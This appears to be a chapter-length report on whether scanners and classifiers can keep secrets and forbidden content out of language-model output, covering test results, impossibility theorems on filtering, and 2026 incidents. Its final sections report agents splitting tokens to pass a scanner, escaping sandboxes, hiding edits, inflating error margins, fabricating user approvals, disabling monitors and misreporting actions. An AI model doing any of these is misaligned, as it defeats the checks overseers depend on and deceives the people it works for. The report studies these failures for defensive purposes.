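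Much of the confidential material also came with a label. Under the policy, the classifier must stop anything that carries a Korean marking for "confidential" or "unreleased", and the researchers found that this rule improved the results more than any other addition. A regular expression could apply most of it. Among the 13 requests that got through, four contained confidential business facts without a marking, five referred to a credential without quoting it, and two contained partial details that became sensitive only in combination. Alder's remark about the letterhead belongs with the first group and the message about Ruth with the last. Calculating a miss rate for either kind would require knowing how many requests of that kind the test contained.

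Alder would also have to decide how much detail to put in the classifier's policy file. A general rule against revealing unannounced mergers keeps the date out of the file and would probably catch "we merge on 3 June", but it would be unlikely to catch a remark about letterhead. To catch that, the file would have to state that Alder is merging and when. It would then expose the secret just as a blocklist would, and Alder would also be sending the secret to the classifier's host with every request.

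Leaks were also much rarer at Alder than in PolicyGuard's test, where two-fifths of the requests were sensitive. In Alder's first week, 50 of 10,000 messages contained a live token. If PolicyGuard did as well on Alder's mail as on its own test, it would catch about 48 of them, eight more than the pattern-based scanner. But it would also raise some 300 false alarms, compared with the scanner's 40, so only one in seven of its alerts would be correct.

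The system might block more harmless requests in practice than it did in the test. The design calls for blocking a request whenever the classifier's answer isn't in the required format, because a missed leak is worse than a delay. About 10% of the answers in the test weren't in that format, and the researchers extracted the decision from them by other means. If those answers were spread evenly across requests, the rule would have blocked about 13% of the harmless ones.

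The 17 requests that PolicyGuard wrongly stopped were typical of what developers write every day. Seven asked about procedures, such as how to replace a key, and contained no key. Five contained obvious placeholder values. Still, PolicyGuard can help prevent accidental leaks of labelled documents or of passwords in unusual formats in ways that a regular expression can't. Most people would tolerate its median delay of two-thirds of a second, though one request in twenty took longer than 2.4 seconds.

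### The same classifier on forbidden content

A scanner for forbidden content has no original to compare against, so it has to judge meaning. *Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) tested two classifiers that companies use for this, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and the gpt-oss-safeguard-20b that did so well in PolicyGuard. The researchers gave 13 language models questions that tend to provoke sensitive answers, and checked whether the classifiers flagged the answers.

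They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score lies between 0 and 1 and stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. Alder's scanner, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of about 0.62. PolicyGuard's is 0.96. Averaged over the 13 models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.17 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.01. If all of a classifier's alerts were correct, a score of 0.17 would mean that it found 9% of the sensitive answers, and a score of 0.01 would mean that it found 0.5%.

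These scores are worse than they look, because on average 78% of the models' unprotected answers contained sensitive material. A program that flagged every answer would therefore have had a precision of 78%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.88. The two classifiers did so badly because they flagged hardly any answers.

The classifiers weren't built for this task, so that doesn't make them bad classifiers. Llama Guard checks for a fixed list of harms, such as violence and harassment. Suleymanov and colleagues were looking for "semantic sensitive information", which covers private attributes like a person's religion, but also damage to someone's reputation and dangerous misinformation. Many of the questions came from fact-checking sites and contained a false premise, and an answer that accepted the premise counted against the model. Much of what the study calls leakage is therefore closer to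 defamation or error than to disclosing a secret.

Another language model, GPT-5, labeled which answers were sensitive. When people checked its labels for 200 unprotected answers, they agreed with it on privacy 97% of the time, but on all three categories at once only 77% of the time. That much disagreement could shift an F1 score noticeably, but not enough to turn 0.01 into a good result.

The same model scored 0.96 in one test and 0.17 in another, so a single accuracy figure for a semantic classifier can mislead. In the first test it had a detailed policy, and many of its targets were credentials, labels or open attempts at manipulation. In the second it had to recognize that a fluent, polite answer harmed someone. Alder's ban on explaining tax fraud falls between the two, because the subject is easy to name in a policy but an explanation of fraud can look much like an explanation of the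 law.

Suleymanov and colleagues propose rewriting sensitive answers instead of blocking them. One model criticises a draft and another edits it, for up to three rounds. The share of answers with sensitive content fell from 78% to 51%, while the usefulness score fell from 6.04 to 5.45 out of 10. Most of the reduction in sensitive content came from an ordinary safety instruction, which on its own lowered the share to 55%. Criticism and editing lowered it by only four more percentage points and used two to four times as much computation as a normal answer.

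Reasoning before answering can also raise or lower the share of sensitive answers a model gives. Without the editing process, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's share from 74% to 84%, perhaps because the model connected more of the public facts. With the editing process, reasoning lowered the share from 47% to 42%. These results come from one small model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

How much users lost varied greatly between models. GPT-5's answers became slightly longer because it tended to add an explanation where it removed a claim. Llama 3.3 70B mostly deleted text, and its average answer shrank from 1,479 characters to 394. Models also began to say that they lacked the information to answer, which is often the right response to a question with a false premise. In a small manual check of ten such replies per model, GPT-5 still gave the user something helpful in eight and Llama 3.3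 70B in four. The researchers had picked questions that tend to provoke bad answers, so these results don't show how often the method would spoil answers to harmless questions, which make up nearly all of what a public chatbot is asked.

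## Arguments that no scanner can be complete

The scanners in the earlier sections all missed something, usually for a known reason, such as a missing rule or a weak model. Better engineering would fix many of these faults, but four mathematical arguments suggest it can never fix them all.

A complete scanner would block everything a policy forbids and pass everything it permits. A useful standard must count false alarms as well as misses, because a scanner that blocks every message has perfect recall.

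### Deciding what a program will do

Before Alder runs a supplier's route planner, it wants to know whether the program will ever send the access token to anyone. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can answer this question for every program. His theorem covers any question about what programs do, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to filters on language models. They state it for Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. L(M) is the set of inputs that a machine M accepts. A policy permits some of these sets and forbids the rest. Unless it permits all of them or none, no algorithm can read the description of an arbitrary M and always report correctly whether the policy permits L(M). The theorem doesn't cover rules about the wording of the code. A scanner can easily check whether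 a program contains `ald_`, but that check doesn't establish what the program will send.

The proof uses a result by Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. If a perfect leak checker existed, someone could take any program Q that has no access to the token and add a line at the end that sends the token. The new program would leak exactly when Q stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether Q stops. Turing proved that this is impossible to do for every program, so a perfect leak checker can't exist.

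This matters for scanners because text can contain programs. Alder's chatbot may write code for a customer, and a customer's message may contain instructions for the model to carry out step by step. Glukhov and colleagues argue that the only general way to learn the outcome of such instructions is to run the model. The theorem doesn't apply to text that isn't a program, such as an invitation to a summer party.

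Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. A program with n bits of memory and no further input has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will run for ever, so in principle Alder could find out whether it stops by waiting that long. But a single kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, states, which is far too many to wait through. Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection, which remains hard even though every infected computer has finite memory.

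A better response to Rice's theorem is to reject every program the checker can't verify. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one whose only mistakes are false alarms. Linux refuses to let users load small programs into its core unless its verifier can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Alder could likewise accept only route planners written in a restricted language that has no command for sending data.

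Refusing every program that a scanner can't verify lowers its precision, and how much depends on where the scanner is used. Alder's outgoing mail contains hardly any programs, so the rule would bother few people there. In a code repository, almost every large program is too complicated to verify, so the rule would stop most of the work.

### When any message could stand for another

Rice's theorem leaves out ordinary prose and real computers. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove another theorem, which applies to any text up to a fixed length. It has three premises:

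1. If a text is forbidden, a reversibly transformed version of it is also forbidden, as long as the recipient knows how to reverse the transformation.
2. The model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes.
3. The recipient may know how to reverse any transformation, and the filter can't find out which.

The first premise is the paper's definition of filtering by meaning. If a text x is outside the permitted set P and the recipient can undo the transformation g, then g(x) is outside P too. The paper derives from the three premises that P must contain every text or none.

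Suppose Alder's policy permits "Thank you for your order" and forbids "We merge on 3 June 2027". Let g be the transformation that swaps these two sentences and leaves every other text unchanged. It is reversible, because applying it twice restores the original. The model could have applied g to the forbidden sentence to produce the polite one, and the recipient may know g. By the first premise, the polite sentence is then forbidden, which contradicts the assumption that the policy permits it. The same reasoning applies to any other permitted sentence, so a single forbidden text makes the whole language forbidden. The published proof swaps equal-sized groups of texts, but swapping one pair is enough.

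In 2023, models often made mistakes when following complicated instructions, and Glukhov and colleagues expected tools that run code to make up for this. Models now write and run code routinely, so the second premise is hard to dispute. A more important limit is that the theorem covers only filters that read the output alone. If the user describes the transformation in the conversation, a filter that reads both sides can find the description. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't apply to such filters, though Rice's theorem may, because the description can itself be a program. They also leave out filters that read the model's internal activity.

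### What the codebook already contains

The third premise allows the recipient to hold any codebook, including one that already contains the secret. For example, a rival's codebook might list "Thank you for your order" as code for "We merge on 3 June 2027". Whoever wrote that entry either already knew the date or guessed it.

Thirty rivals could each hold a codebook that decodes the same polite sentence to a different day in June. All thirty would get a date from the sentence, and 29 of them would be wrong. If Alder's chatbot thanks every customer in the same words, the sentence gives nobody a reason to prefer one codebook to another. The theorem still treats the sentence as forbidden, because its definition covers anything a recipient could turn into the forbidden text, even if the result isn't evidence of anything.

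The premise is much more reasonable when the codebook doesn't depend on the secret. Suppose the rival has assigned a polite phrase to each of the thirty days of June in advance. The list doesn't reveal the real date, since it includes every day. If the model has access to the real date and uses the matching phrase, the message contains that information.

So Alder only has to worry about codebooks that are rules somebody could write down without knowing the secret. For a long secret, such a rule has to be short, because no computer could store a table with a separate entry for each of the about 5 × 10⁷¹ strings of forty letters and digits. Glukhov and colleagues similarly concede that attackers usually don't know in advance what the filter permits, so they would rely on a general method such as encryption, and that a filter can block encrypted text unless the sender also hides it by steganography.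 Even so, there are far more short rules than any filter could try.

### Certainty and risk

With the third premise narrowed in this way, Alder still can't be certain that a message is harmless to every possible recipient, but it can make leaks much rarer. In the first week, Alder's scanner caught 40 of the 50 messages that contained a live token. The senders were careless and had no codebook, so the theorem had no bearing on the result.

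Glukhov and colleagues recommend that providers treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users. They also call the use of language models as filters "fundamentally misguided". That goes further than their theorem supports, because a proof that some leaks will always be possible doesn't show how many leaks a filter would stop.

How much a filter helps against a deliberate leak depends on what happens after an alert. Imagine a thief who tries to mail Alder's token out in one disguise after another, and a scanner that catches each attempt with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. If nothing happens to the thief after an alert, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

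1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If Alder uses the same scanner but cancels the token at the first alert, the thief succeeds only if the first attempt gets through, which has a probability of 1%. Alder has nothing to cancel when the secret is the merger date, but it can suspend the sender's account. A public chatbot whose blocked users open new accounts is closer to the 63% case.

The 99% is the doubtful part of this calculation, because a thief with a copy of the scanner can test disguises in private and send only one that passes.

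### The same output from two programs

The problem with the thirty codebooks disappears if the test for a leak is whether a different secret would have changed the message. In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer turned this idea into a definition of security called noninterference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can observe.

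The definition also works for a single program. Let h be a secret input, l a public one, and O(h, l) what an outsider can observe of the output. The program satisfies noninterference if

O(h, l) = O(h′, l) for all h, h′ and l.

In words, changing the secret while keeping everything else the same never changes what the outsider observes.

Consider two programs with access to one secret bit, which is 1 if Alder's board has approved the merger and 0 if it hasn't:

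| Secret bit | Program A prints | Program B prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | nothing |
| 1 | yes | yes |

Program A satisfies noninterference because it prints "yes" whatever the board decides, while program B violates it by printing "yes" only if the board has approved. When the board has approved, both programs print "yes", but a rival learns the decision only if program B is running and the rival knows that. A scanner that receives only the word "yes", however sophisticated, must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. When the board hasn't approved, program B reveals that by printing nothing, which leaves the scanner no message to inspect.

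The rival may not know which program is running. If both programs and both values of the bit seemed equally likely beforehand, "yes" is consistent with three of the four combinations. The bit is 1 in two of those three, so the rival's confidence that the board has approved rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The amount that leaks therefore depends on what the recipient knows about the sender, as well as on the program.

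Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider put this into a general theory around 2010. They call the record of a single run a trace. A property, in their sense, is a set of acceptable traces, so a checker can judge each run by itself. "No message contains the token" is a property. A hyperproperty, such as noninterference, is a set of acceptable sets of traces, so a checker has to consider all the program's possible runs together.

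Programs A and B show why no ordinary property could replace it. A third program, C, never prints anything, so it is harmless. A rule that judges runs one at a time and accepts the harmless programs must accept the run "bit 1, printed yes", because program A can produce it, and the run "bit 0, printed nothing", because program C can. These are the only two runs of program B, so the rule accepts program B as well. Even a monitor with access to the secret bit would therefore fail if it looked at one run at a time.

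Alder can test whether a program's output depends on the token by running it once with the real token and once with a fake one, keeping everything else the same. If the program involves no chance, any difference between the outputs proves that the output depends on the token. Identical outputs don't prove that it doesn't, because a different fake token might have changed the output, and Alder can't try all 5 × 10⁷¹ possible tokens. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so Alder also has to fix the random numbers or compare frequencies over many runs.

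The word "yes" is an extreme example because it is short and common. By contrast, a message that contains Alder's whole token almost certainly depends on that token. A single output can therefore be overwhelming evidence of a leak, but it can't prove that nothing leaked.

A more serious objection is that noninterference forbids too much. Every login page violates it, because a refusal reveals that the guess was wrong. For a four-digit code, a refusal rules out one possibility in 10,000 and so leaks log₂(10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.00014 bits, which is too little to concern a bank. A language model that has read the merger date may word almost any later sentence slightly differently because of it. It would then violate noninterference constantly, mostly in ways that nobody could learn anything from.

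Practical systems therefore allow specific exceptions or limit how much can leak. Information-flow control, covered in a later section, tracks data through the system, so it doesn't have to check the finished output.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter might have all the information it needs and still be unable to work out the answer in time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a powerful model that its user doesn't trust and a filter that checks each prompt but uses less compute than the model. The paper assumes that the filter has to let ordinary prompts through and that people can word an ordinary prompt in many ways.

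The main theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation, and using many computers at once doesn't speed it up. The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that make it produce harmful output, and any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to tell those prompts from ordinary ones. In outline, the wording of the harmful prompt hides a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

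Other versions of the theorem cover more powerful filters, including any whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. In these versions, the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the proof requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the model instead has a public key, available even to the filter, the proof requires public-key encryption.

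A separate theorem concerns filters on outputs. For every model, there is an altered model and a definition of harm such that the altered model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues also show that when a filter rewords prompts, a hidden instruction can survive any edits that a suitable watermark (a hidden mark of where a text came from) would survive. They acknowledge that nobody has yet fully proved that a watermark can survive such rewording.

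Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that the protection has to involve the model's internals. This conclusion is weakened by the fact that each theorem shows only that some model exists that such filters can't make safe. They admit that the model they designed may behave in a contrived way, since they built it to look for hidden puzzles. The proof gives no reason to think that a model Alder buys from a reputable company would do this. They reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real attacks before. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network that had once seemed purely theoretical.

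That answer is somewhat persuasive, because Meier and colleagues trained language models to hide secrets in their replies, and someone could plausibly train one to act on hidden instructions too. But someone has to do that training, so the theorem is more useful for judging the danger of a tampered model than the reliability of filters in general.

The formal version of the main theorem is also narrower than the summary suggests. If the model takes about t steps for each piece of text, the result covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the result would cover filters limited to well under a million. Whatever ε is, once t is large enough, the result doesn't cover a filter that always gets a tenth as much computation as the model.

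The hidden instruction is also short, with a length in bits proportional to log λ, where λ sets the size of the numbers in the puzzle. For λ = 2,048, log₂ λ is 11, so the instruction works much like a number that picks one harmful prompt from a list, and the model must already know the list. The versions with keys allow longer instructions.

Alder could therefore spend more on its filter. Ball and colleagues reply that a filter as capable as the model would itself need checking, and that its owner might as well use it in place of the model. This is a fair point about cost, but it is less convincing if Alder has two equally capable models from unrelated suppliers. Even if Alder trusted neither completely, an attacker would have to tamper with both.

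The theorem on outputs depends on an unusual definition of harm. A text counts as harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution. In the main version, solving the puzzle takes exponential time, so hardly any real recipient could act on the text. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would also work, but only against weaker filters.

### The assumptions after 2026

Research with AI models overturned several beliefs about hard problems in 2026, so an argument that rests on hard problems needs checking against the results. One of those beliefs was the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted it in October, and a simpler refutation followed, as Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

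None of the theorems by Ball and colleagues assumes this hypothesis. One-way functions only have to resist attackers limited to polynomial time, and a method can be faster than exponential and still take much longer than that. Mathematicians had faster-than-exponential methods for factoring, the problem behind the RSA cryptosystem, long before 2026. OpenAI's new algorithm isn't a practical threat either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it merely tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

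The time-lock puzzles are in more doubt. Ball and colleagues use a kind based on RSA, in which the maker multiplies two large prime numbers. Anyone who can recover the primes from the product can skip the long computation. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't say which systems. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

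The companies and government officials described the threat as not immediate, according to their joint statement and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The RSA assumption therefore still stands, but confidence in it is much lower than in 2025. If factoring took little computation, a filter could solve the puzzles almost as quickly as their makers can, and the proofs of the main theorem and the output theorem would fail.

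That wouldn't show that filters work, because somebody might prove the same theorems using a different puzzle. Cryptographers have already built time-lock puzzles from learning with errors, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with these, because the proof needs puzzles that look like random data.

In November, Anthropic shared a new attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, concludes in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs a large quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even against the smallest versions of the current standards. Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for lattices without that structure, which ordinary learning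 with errors uses. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that rely on the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis.

The versions with keys hold up better. Public-key encryption doesn't have to use RSA, and the joint statement says the weaknesses don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards. There are even more candidates for one-way functions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher.

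If an attacker and a model share a random key as long as the instruction, the attacker can hide one instruction perfectly. This doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard to compute, but it works only if the model decrypts the instruction and follows it.

The four arguments depend on different assumptions, so they leave different protections open:

| Argument | What it assumes | What it proves | What it leaves possible |
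|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Programs of every kind, with unlimited memory | No checker is right about the behaviour of every program | Refusing every program that the checker can't verify |
| The theorem by Glukhov and colleagues | The model can apply any reversible transformation, the recipient may know any, and the filter reads only the output | A policy about meaning must permit every output or none | Catching accidents and known encodings, or reading the whole conversation |
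| Noninterference and hyperproperties | Any dependence of the output on the secret is a leak | A single output can't prove that nothing leaked | Recognising a long secret, comparing runs, or tracking data |
| The theorems by Ball and colleagues | A model built to act on hidden instructions or to hide harm in its outputs, and in most cases an unproved cryptographic assumption | For some models, no efficient outside filter is reliable | Filtering models that nobody has tampered with, or inspecting a model's internals |

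## Whether capable models evade scanners unprompted

The theorems by Ball and colleagues concern models built to get past filters, and Meier and colleagues trained their models to leak. Neither result shows whether an ordinary model with an ordinary task would disguise a token to get it past a scanner. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a case of roughly this kind. OpenAI's involved a scanner for secrets, and Anthropic's involved checks on what an agent may do.

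### Ability and tendency

A model's ability to evade a check is how often it succeeds when it tries. Its tendency is how often it tries when a check blocks it. The chance that a session ends in evasion is roughly

P(evasion) = P(block) × P(attempt given a block) × P(success given an attempt).

Tests that tell a model to evade mainly measure the last factor. Karpov, for example, told models to hide numbers in their answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a test that tells a model to finish an ordinary task and a harmful one without looking suspicious to a monitor. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 at most 3%. Those figures would matter to Alder if somebody had told its agent to leak, but they don't show how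 often the agent would try on its own.

### What counts as unprompted

Testers can push a model towards evasion through their instructions, even without asking for it. Fortune (2026) describes earlier tests in which models deceived their developers after being strongly instructed to pursue a goal. In one, Claude 3 Opus copied what it took to be its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another server, then lied about it. Because the instructions put so much pressure on the models, these tests are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

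A single session can also mix prompted and unprompted behavior. During a test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

An attacker's influence is harder to rule out because the instructions may be in a web page or file that the user never opened. An investigator would need to check everything the model read.

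Training can affect what a model does even when nothing in the session prompts the behavior. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with different safeguards, some training tasks began at a login screen, gave the model no password, and accidentally rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then built separate tasks with the same obstacle, and every Claude model it tested tried to get credentials in every trial. In about 20% of trials, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the test environment in more serious ways. Because all the models tried to get credentials, it's unclear from this test how much of the habit came from those particular training tasks.

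The investigator would also have to show why the model changed the text. A token can be split for innocent reasons, such as a line break in an encoded file. Sometimes the model's written reasoning gives the purpose. If it doesn't, the investigator can run the same task many times both with and without the scanner. A disguise that appears only when the scanner is on is a response to the scanner, and the repeated runs also measure how often the model does this.

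### The token at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI described several incidents with an internal model that it had trained to work on its own for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

In one session, a user asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected an access token in this attempt and blocked it. The model then disguised the token, partly by splitting it so that the scanner would not find it whole. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

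This is good evidence of unprompted evasion. OpenAI mentions no instruction to evade and no attacker, and the model's own words show its purpose, so a comparison run with the scanner off is less necessary. OpenAI doesn't say whether the disguised attempt worked, whether the model ever obtained the solutions, how often such cases occurred, or whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. The model was also misbehaving before it encountered the scanner, since it was already trying to take other systems' answers.

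A second incident shows how conflicting instructions can lead to the same behaviour. OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public programming contest only in the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those. Although nobody had told it to escape its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to prevent this, it spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then published the result.

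OpenAI writes that earlier models would stop at such a barrier and return to the user, but also that they failed to find vulnerabilities and gave up. If they stopped at once, the new model has a stronger tendency to evade, but if they searched and failed, part of the difference is ability. The blogger thezvi argues that something has already gone badly wrong once a model looks for a way out, even if it fails.

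OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and let users see more of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of sessions where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity, but it published no counts. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

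### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April card describes a closely similar case. An early version of Mythos Preview, running in Claude Code, tried to start a program with higher permissions than it was supposed to use, and an automatic permission check blocked the attempt. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again, but a further check stopped it.

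Some early versions also hid their actions from people. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, and kept the edits out of the Git history. Another accidentally made a database search too broad and found the answer to its task in records it was not supposed to read. It submitted the answer without mentioning this, and widened the stated margin of error so the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

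According to Anthropic, clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts (records of whole sessions), and its monitoring found none from the final version. Attempts to get around any kind of restriction were more common, but made up less than 0.01% of completions (single model responses). These attempts were never subtle and often failed. In one type of case, a classifier that checked the model's commands was down, and the model tried unsuccessfully to get past it by encoding the commands in base64.

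Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the first version for such problems before letting staff use it widely. The tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered only through monitored use. They included too few of the long sessions in which it occurs.

### Later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Mythos 5, like Mythos Preview, still sometimes took reckless actions in service of a user's goals. Among the model's shortcomings, it lists a case in which Mythos 5 tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review.

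The September card for Fable 5.1 describes a faulty security check that used a regular expression to recognise certain commands and was blocking everything the model tried to do with Git. The model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognise it, but a separate safeguard blocked the rewritten command. The method was similar to the one in the token case, but the stakes were much lower because the command was harmless and the check was broken.

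In a more troubling case from the same card, a check required the user's explicit approval before the model could delete something, and the model quoted an approval that the user had never written. No improvement to a pattern would have helped, because the model supplied what the check looked for. Anthropic found each of these kinds of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and thinks that Fable 5.1 probably gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5.

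OpenAI's disclosures in October were less reassuring than its July account. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two incidents in which coding agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and one of them gave a false answer about it afterwards. The reason is still unknown, according to *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a third case, in which a research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. These incidents show that OpenAI can't count on its agents to be as open as the July model was, though none of them involved getting a secret past a scanner.

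### Rates with the wrong denominator

An evasion rate of 0.01% of completions doesn't show how often a model tries to get around a block, because most completions never meet one. Suppose Alder's coding agent produces a million completions in a month, and a monitor finds 90 attempts to get around a check, or 0.009% of completions. If checks blocked the agent 300,000 times that month, it tried to evade 0.03% of blocks, but if they blocked it only 300 times, it tried to evade 30% of them. Neither company reports how many blocks its models met, so this rate can't be calculated from their figures.

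The rate after a block is almost certainly higher than the published one. According to Anthropic's April card, attempts were most common when the model lacked the access it needed or when a fault stopped it from finishing. The password test is an extreme example, since every trial included both an obstacle and an attempt to get credentials. Guessing a password on a test computer differs from disguising a token, so the 100% rate can't be assumed for scanners, but it does show how far a rate can rise when every case counted contains an obstacle.

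Finding no cover-ups in the final Mythos Preview is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a cover-up occurs with probability p in each of n independent transcripts, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If Anthropic had checked a million transcripts from the final version and found no cover-ups, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, which is above the limit it reported for the early versions. The card doesn't include the number of transcripts from the final version that the monitor checked. This figure also depends on the monitor noticing every cover-up, and a monitor is likely to miss the successful ones.

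Some incidents go unnoticed at first. In September, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. When the partner searched older records, it found that Fable 5 had done the same. OpenAI's counts are also incomplete. Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive on an "extensive and ongoing review" of how the company's agents had used the internet during training and testing.

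The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of the September card's alignment section with internal discussions. The model found the draft accurate but had reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". For example, Anthropic had internally grouped the partner's sandbox incident with two other observations, but the card covered those two only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it considered them less concerning and would need outside approval to describe them. A review by the developer's own model is not independent, but Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the reservations.

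Companies are hard to compare because a developer that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds will appear to have worse models than one that does neither. The token case is public only because OpenAI chose to describe it. It proves that the behaviour occurs, but not that OpenAI's models do it often or more than other companies' models do.

Laboratory tests could supply a proper denominator, because the tester decides how many blocks there are. For instance, Anthropic reports that attackers' planted instructions succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 in one test of computer use. But when a test measures unprompted behaviour, a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that signs of test awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for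 Claude Mythos 5.2, the November model, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

In April, Anthropic tried to estimate the effect by suppressing the internal activity associated with tests in an early version of Mythos Preview. Some bad behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, while deception changed little. These results are mildly reassuring about the April model, but they may not hold for a model that recognises tests more often.

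### Why a model might do it

OpenAI's main explanation is persistence, since small chances add up over many blocks. If a model has a 1% chance of trying a workaround each time it is blocked, the chance that it tries at least once is about 3% over three blocks and about 50% over seventy. Two models with the same tendency at each block could therefore have very different records if one gives up after three blocks and the other carries on for seventy. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which concerns a break-in by its agents at a site for sharing AI models, also includes the lesson that persistence "can amplify misalignment". But persistence doesn't explain why a model tries a disguise, since the July model could have persisted by asking for access or by working on the problem itself.

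The model may have had little reason to ask. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as part of the background to the break-in. If training rewards only finished tasks, a model gets no reward for stopping to report a block but may get full reward for finding a way around it. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that this happened with the token, but the login screens at Anthropic show how easily it can happen by accident.

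A less alarming possibility is that the models were imitating programmers, who often reword a command to satisfy a faulty check. Models learn from what programmers write. This explanation fits the broken Git check very well, but it fits the token case less well because that scanner was working and had found a real token. Still, a model that had learned the habit from broken checks might apply it to working ones.

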